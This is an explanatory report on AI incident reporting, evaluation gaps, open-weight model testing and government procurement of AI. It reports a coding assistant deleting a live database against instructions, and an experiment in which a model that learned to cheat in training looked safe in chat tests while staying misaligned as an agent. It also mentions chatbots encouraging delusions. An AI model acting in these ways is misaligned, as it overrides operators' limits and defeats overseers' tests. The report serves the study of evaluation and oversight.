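Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. They are a poor measure of how common those harms are, because databases use different criteria and depend heavily on news coverage. Even with perfect reporting, interpreting a count requires knowing how much the systems were used. If incidents double while use triples, the rate per use has fallen by a third.

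Agencies also differ in what they count as an incident. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA on agents that break their operator's limits excludes actions caused mainly by an attacker's hidden instructions. Japan's AI Safety Institute defines an AI incident more broadly, including unexpected behaviour that departs from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds the risk that an organisation or society accepts. Dangerous medical advice from a chatbot could count under the Japanese definition but probably not under the American one.

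The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presented *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) at a NIST workshop in May 2026. The Forum distinguished between formal reporting to an authority, continuous exchange of safety information, and containing an incident. It warned against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis, and against assuming that a duty to report makes an organisation able to respond.

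AI companies have an interest in longer deadlines for reporting incidents, but a hasty report can be wrong about the cause. Regulators could ask for a short notice within days and a full analysis later.

Japan's work concentrates on response. Japan AISI's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), published in January, starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable". It extends NIST's guidance on cybersecurity incidents, which its authors consider inadequate for systems whose behaviour changes during operation. It asks whether staff can see what an AI system is doing and whether they can limit the damage:

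| | Staff can limit the damage | Staff can't limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can see the cause** | They can contain the fault and recover quickly | They recognise the fault but can't intervene |
| **Staff can't see the cause** | They may shut down more than necessary | The fault is unmanaged, the most dangerous case |

Suppose an agent that handles refunds starts paying the wrong customers. If staff have logs that let them trace the error to one outdated document, and controls that let them block refunds based on it, the agent can keep doing its other work. Otherwise, they may have to switch off the whole service. Japan AISI describes the book as an outline of the need for such preparation, not a list of best practices, so organisations still have to work out the technical details.

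### How test scores compare with performance in use

Many tests use a model's API, while most people use a chatbot's website or app, which may have different instructions and filters. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They ran 56 conversations, each with 20 replies, in which another AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Human graders recorded good behaviour, such as suggesting outside help, and bad behaviour, such as encouraging a delusion.

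Taking severity into account, ChatGPT-4o behaved badly nearly twice as much through the API as it did on the website. It suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. With ChatGPT-5, the website version behaved worse, but the difference was smaller. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction to API results.

Kirgis and colleagues also tested one endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its balance of harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. The sizes of all these differences are uncertain because each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, and the human graders agreed only moderately. The users were simulated, so the study shows how the products respond but not how they affect real people.

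Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents did worse when someone reworded their instructions without changing the meaning, though most coped well when a tool failed or data arrived in a different format. A benchmark with one wording per task can therefore overstate how well an agent will serve customers who phrase things differently. The researchers also mention failures in real use, including a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

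Chat tests can fail to show how a model will behave as an agent. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which a model learned to cheat during training and became misaligned in other ways. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look safe in chat tests, but the misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent.

Tests can better predict how a model will behave after release if they resemble real use. Carroll (2026) found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that simulated deployment gave useful estimates of how often a model would misbehave after release. The estimates were still informative when the simulations started from public chat datasets, so outside testers could use the method without a company's private logs. But old conversations can't represent uses that appear only after a model gains new abilities, so developers would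 still need to monitor the model after release.

### Open-weight models

Institutes can usually test an open-weight model only after its release, as CAISI did with the DeepSeek and GLM models. By then, people can remove its safeguards by training it further, and the developer can't recall the copies they have downloaded. The most relevant test for misuse is therefore one run without safeguards, ideally after some fine-tuning that an attacker could afford.

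Monitoring is also harder, because no company has logs from every copy. Developers can study the versions they host, but people who want to misuse a model can run it privately. Incident reports may reveal some of this misuse, usually after the harm has happened.

Open weights let testers keep an exact copy of a model, rerun it years later, and compare it with the version that a hosting company offers. This comparison matters because, of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected, 34 were in open-weight models. That is partly because most of the endpoints they tracked belonged to companies that host such models, but those endpoints also averaged about 1.1 suspected changes each per year, compared with 0.3 for the endpoints of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure. A public body that needs a stable model may therefore do better to run its own copy than to rely on a hosted version with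 the same name.

### Testing by government buyers

Agencies buying a hosted model can't keep their own copy. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reports that officials buy AI as a continuing service and find it difficult to test it early and evaluate it continuously. A model that passed its tests when the agency signed the contract may change before the contract ends.

The March 2026 agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration (GSA) covers USAi, the government's shared AI platform. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says the work will produce guidelines for testing models before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. GSA says CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models on real federal work. The two organisations also plan checklists for other agencies.

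More than 25 agencies were using USAi by June, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026). Sharing tests saves agencies from repeating work, but a shared score can't replace testing a model on an agency's own task, because a model that summarises regulations well may still make mistakes with benefit claims.

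Agencies could also share what goes wrong. GAO recommended that GSA and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs require officials to systematically collect lessons from AI purchases, and all four agreed. Contracts could also require vendors to announce updates and keep the old version available long enough for the agency to run both versions on the same requests.
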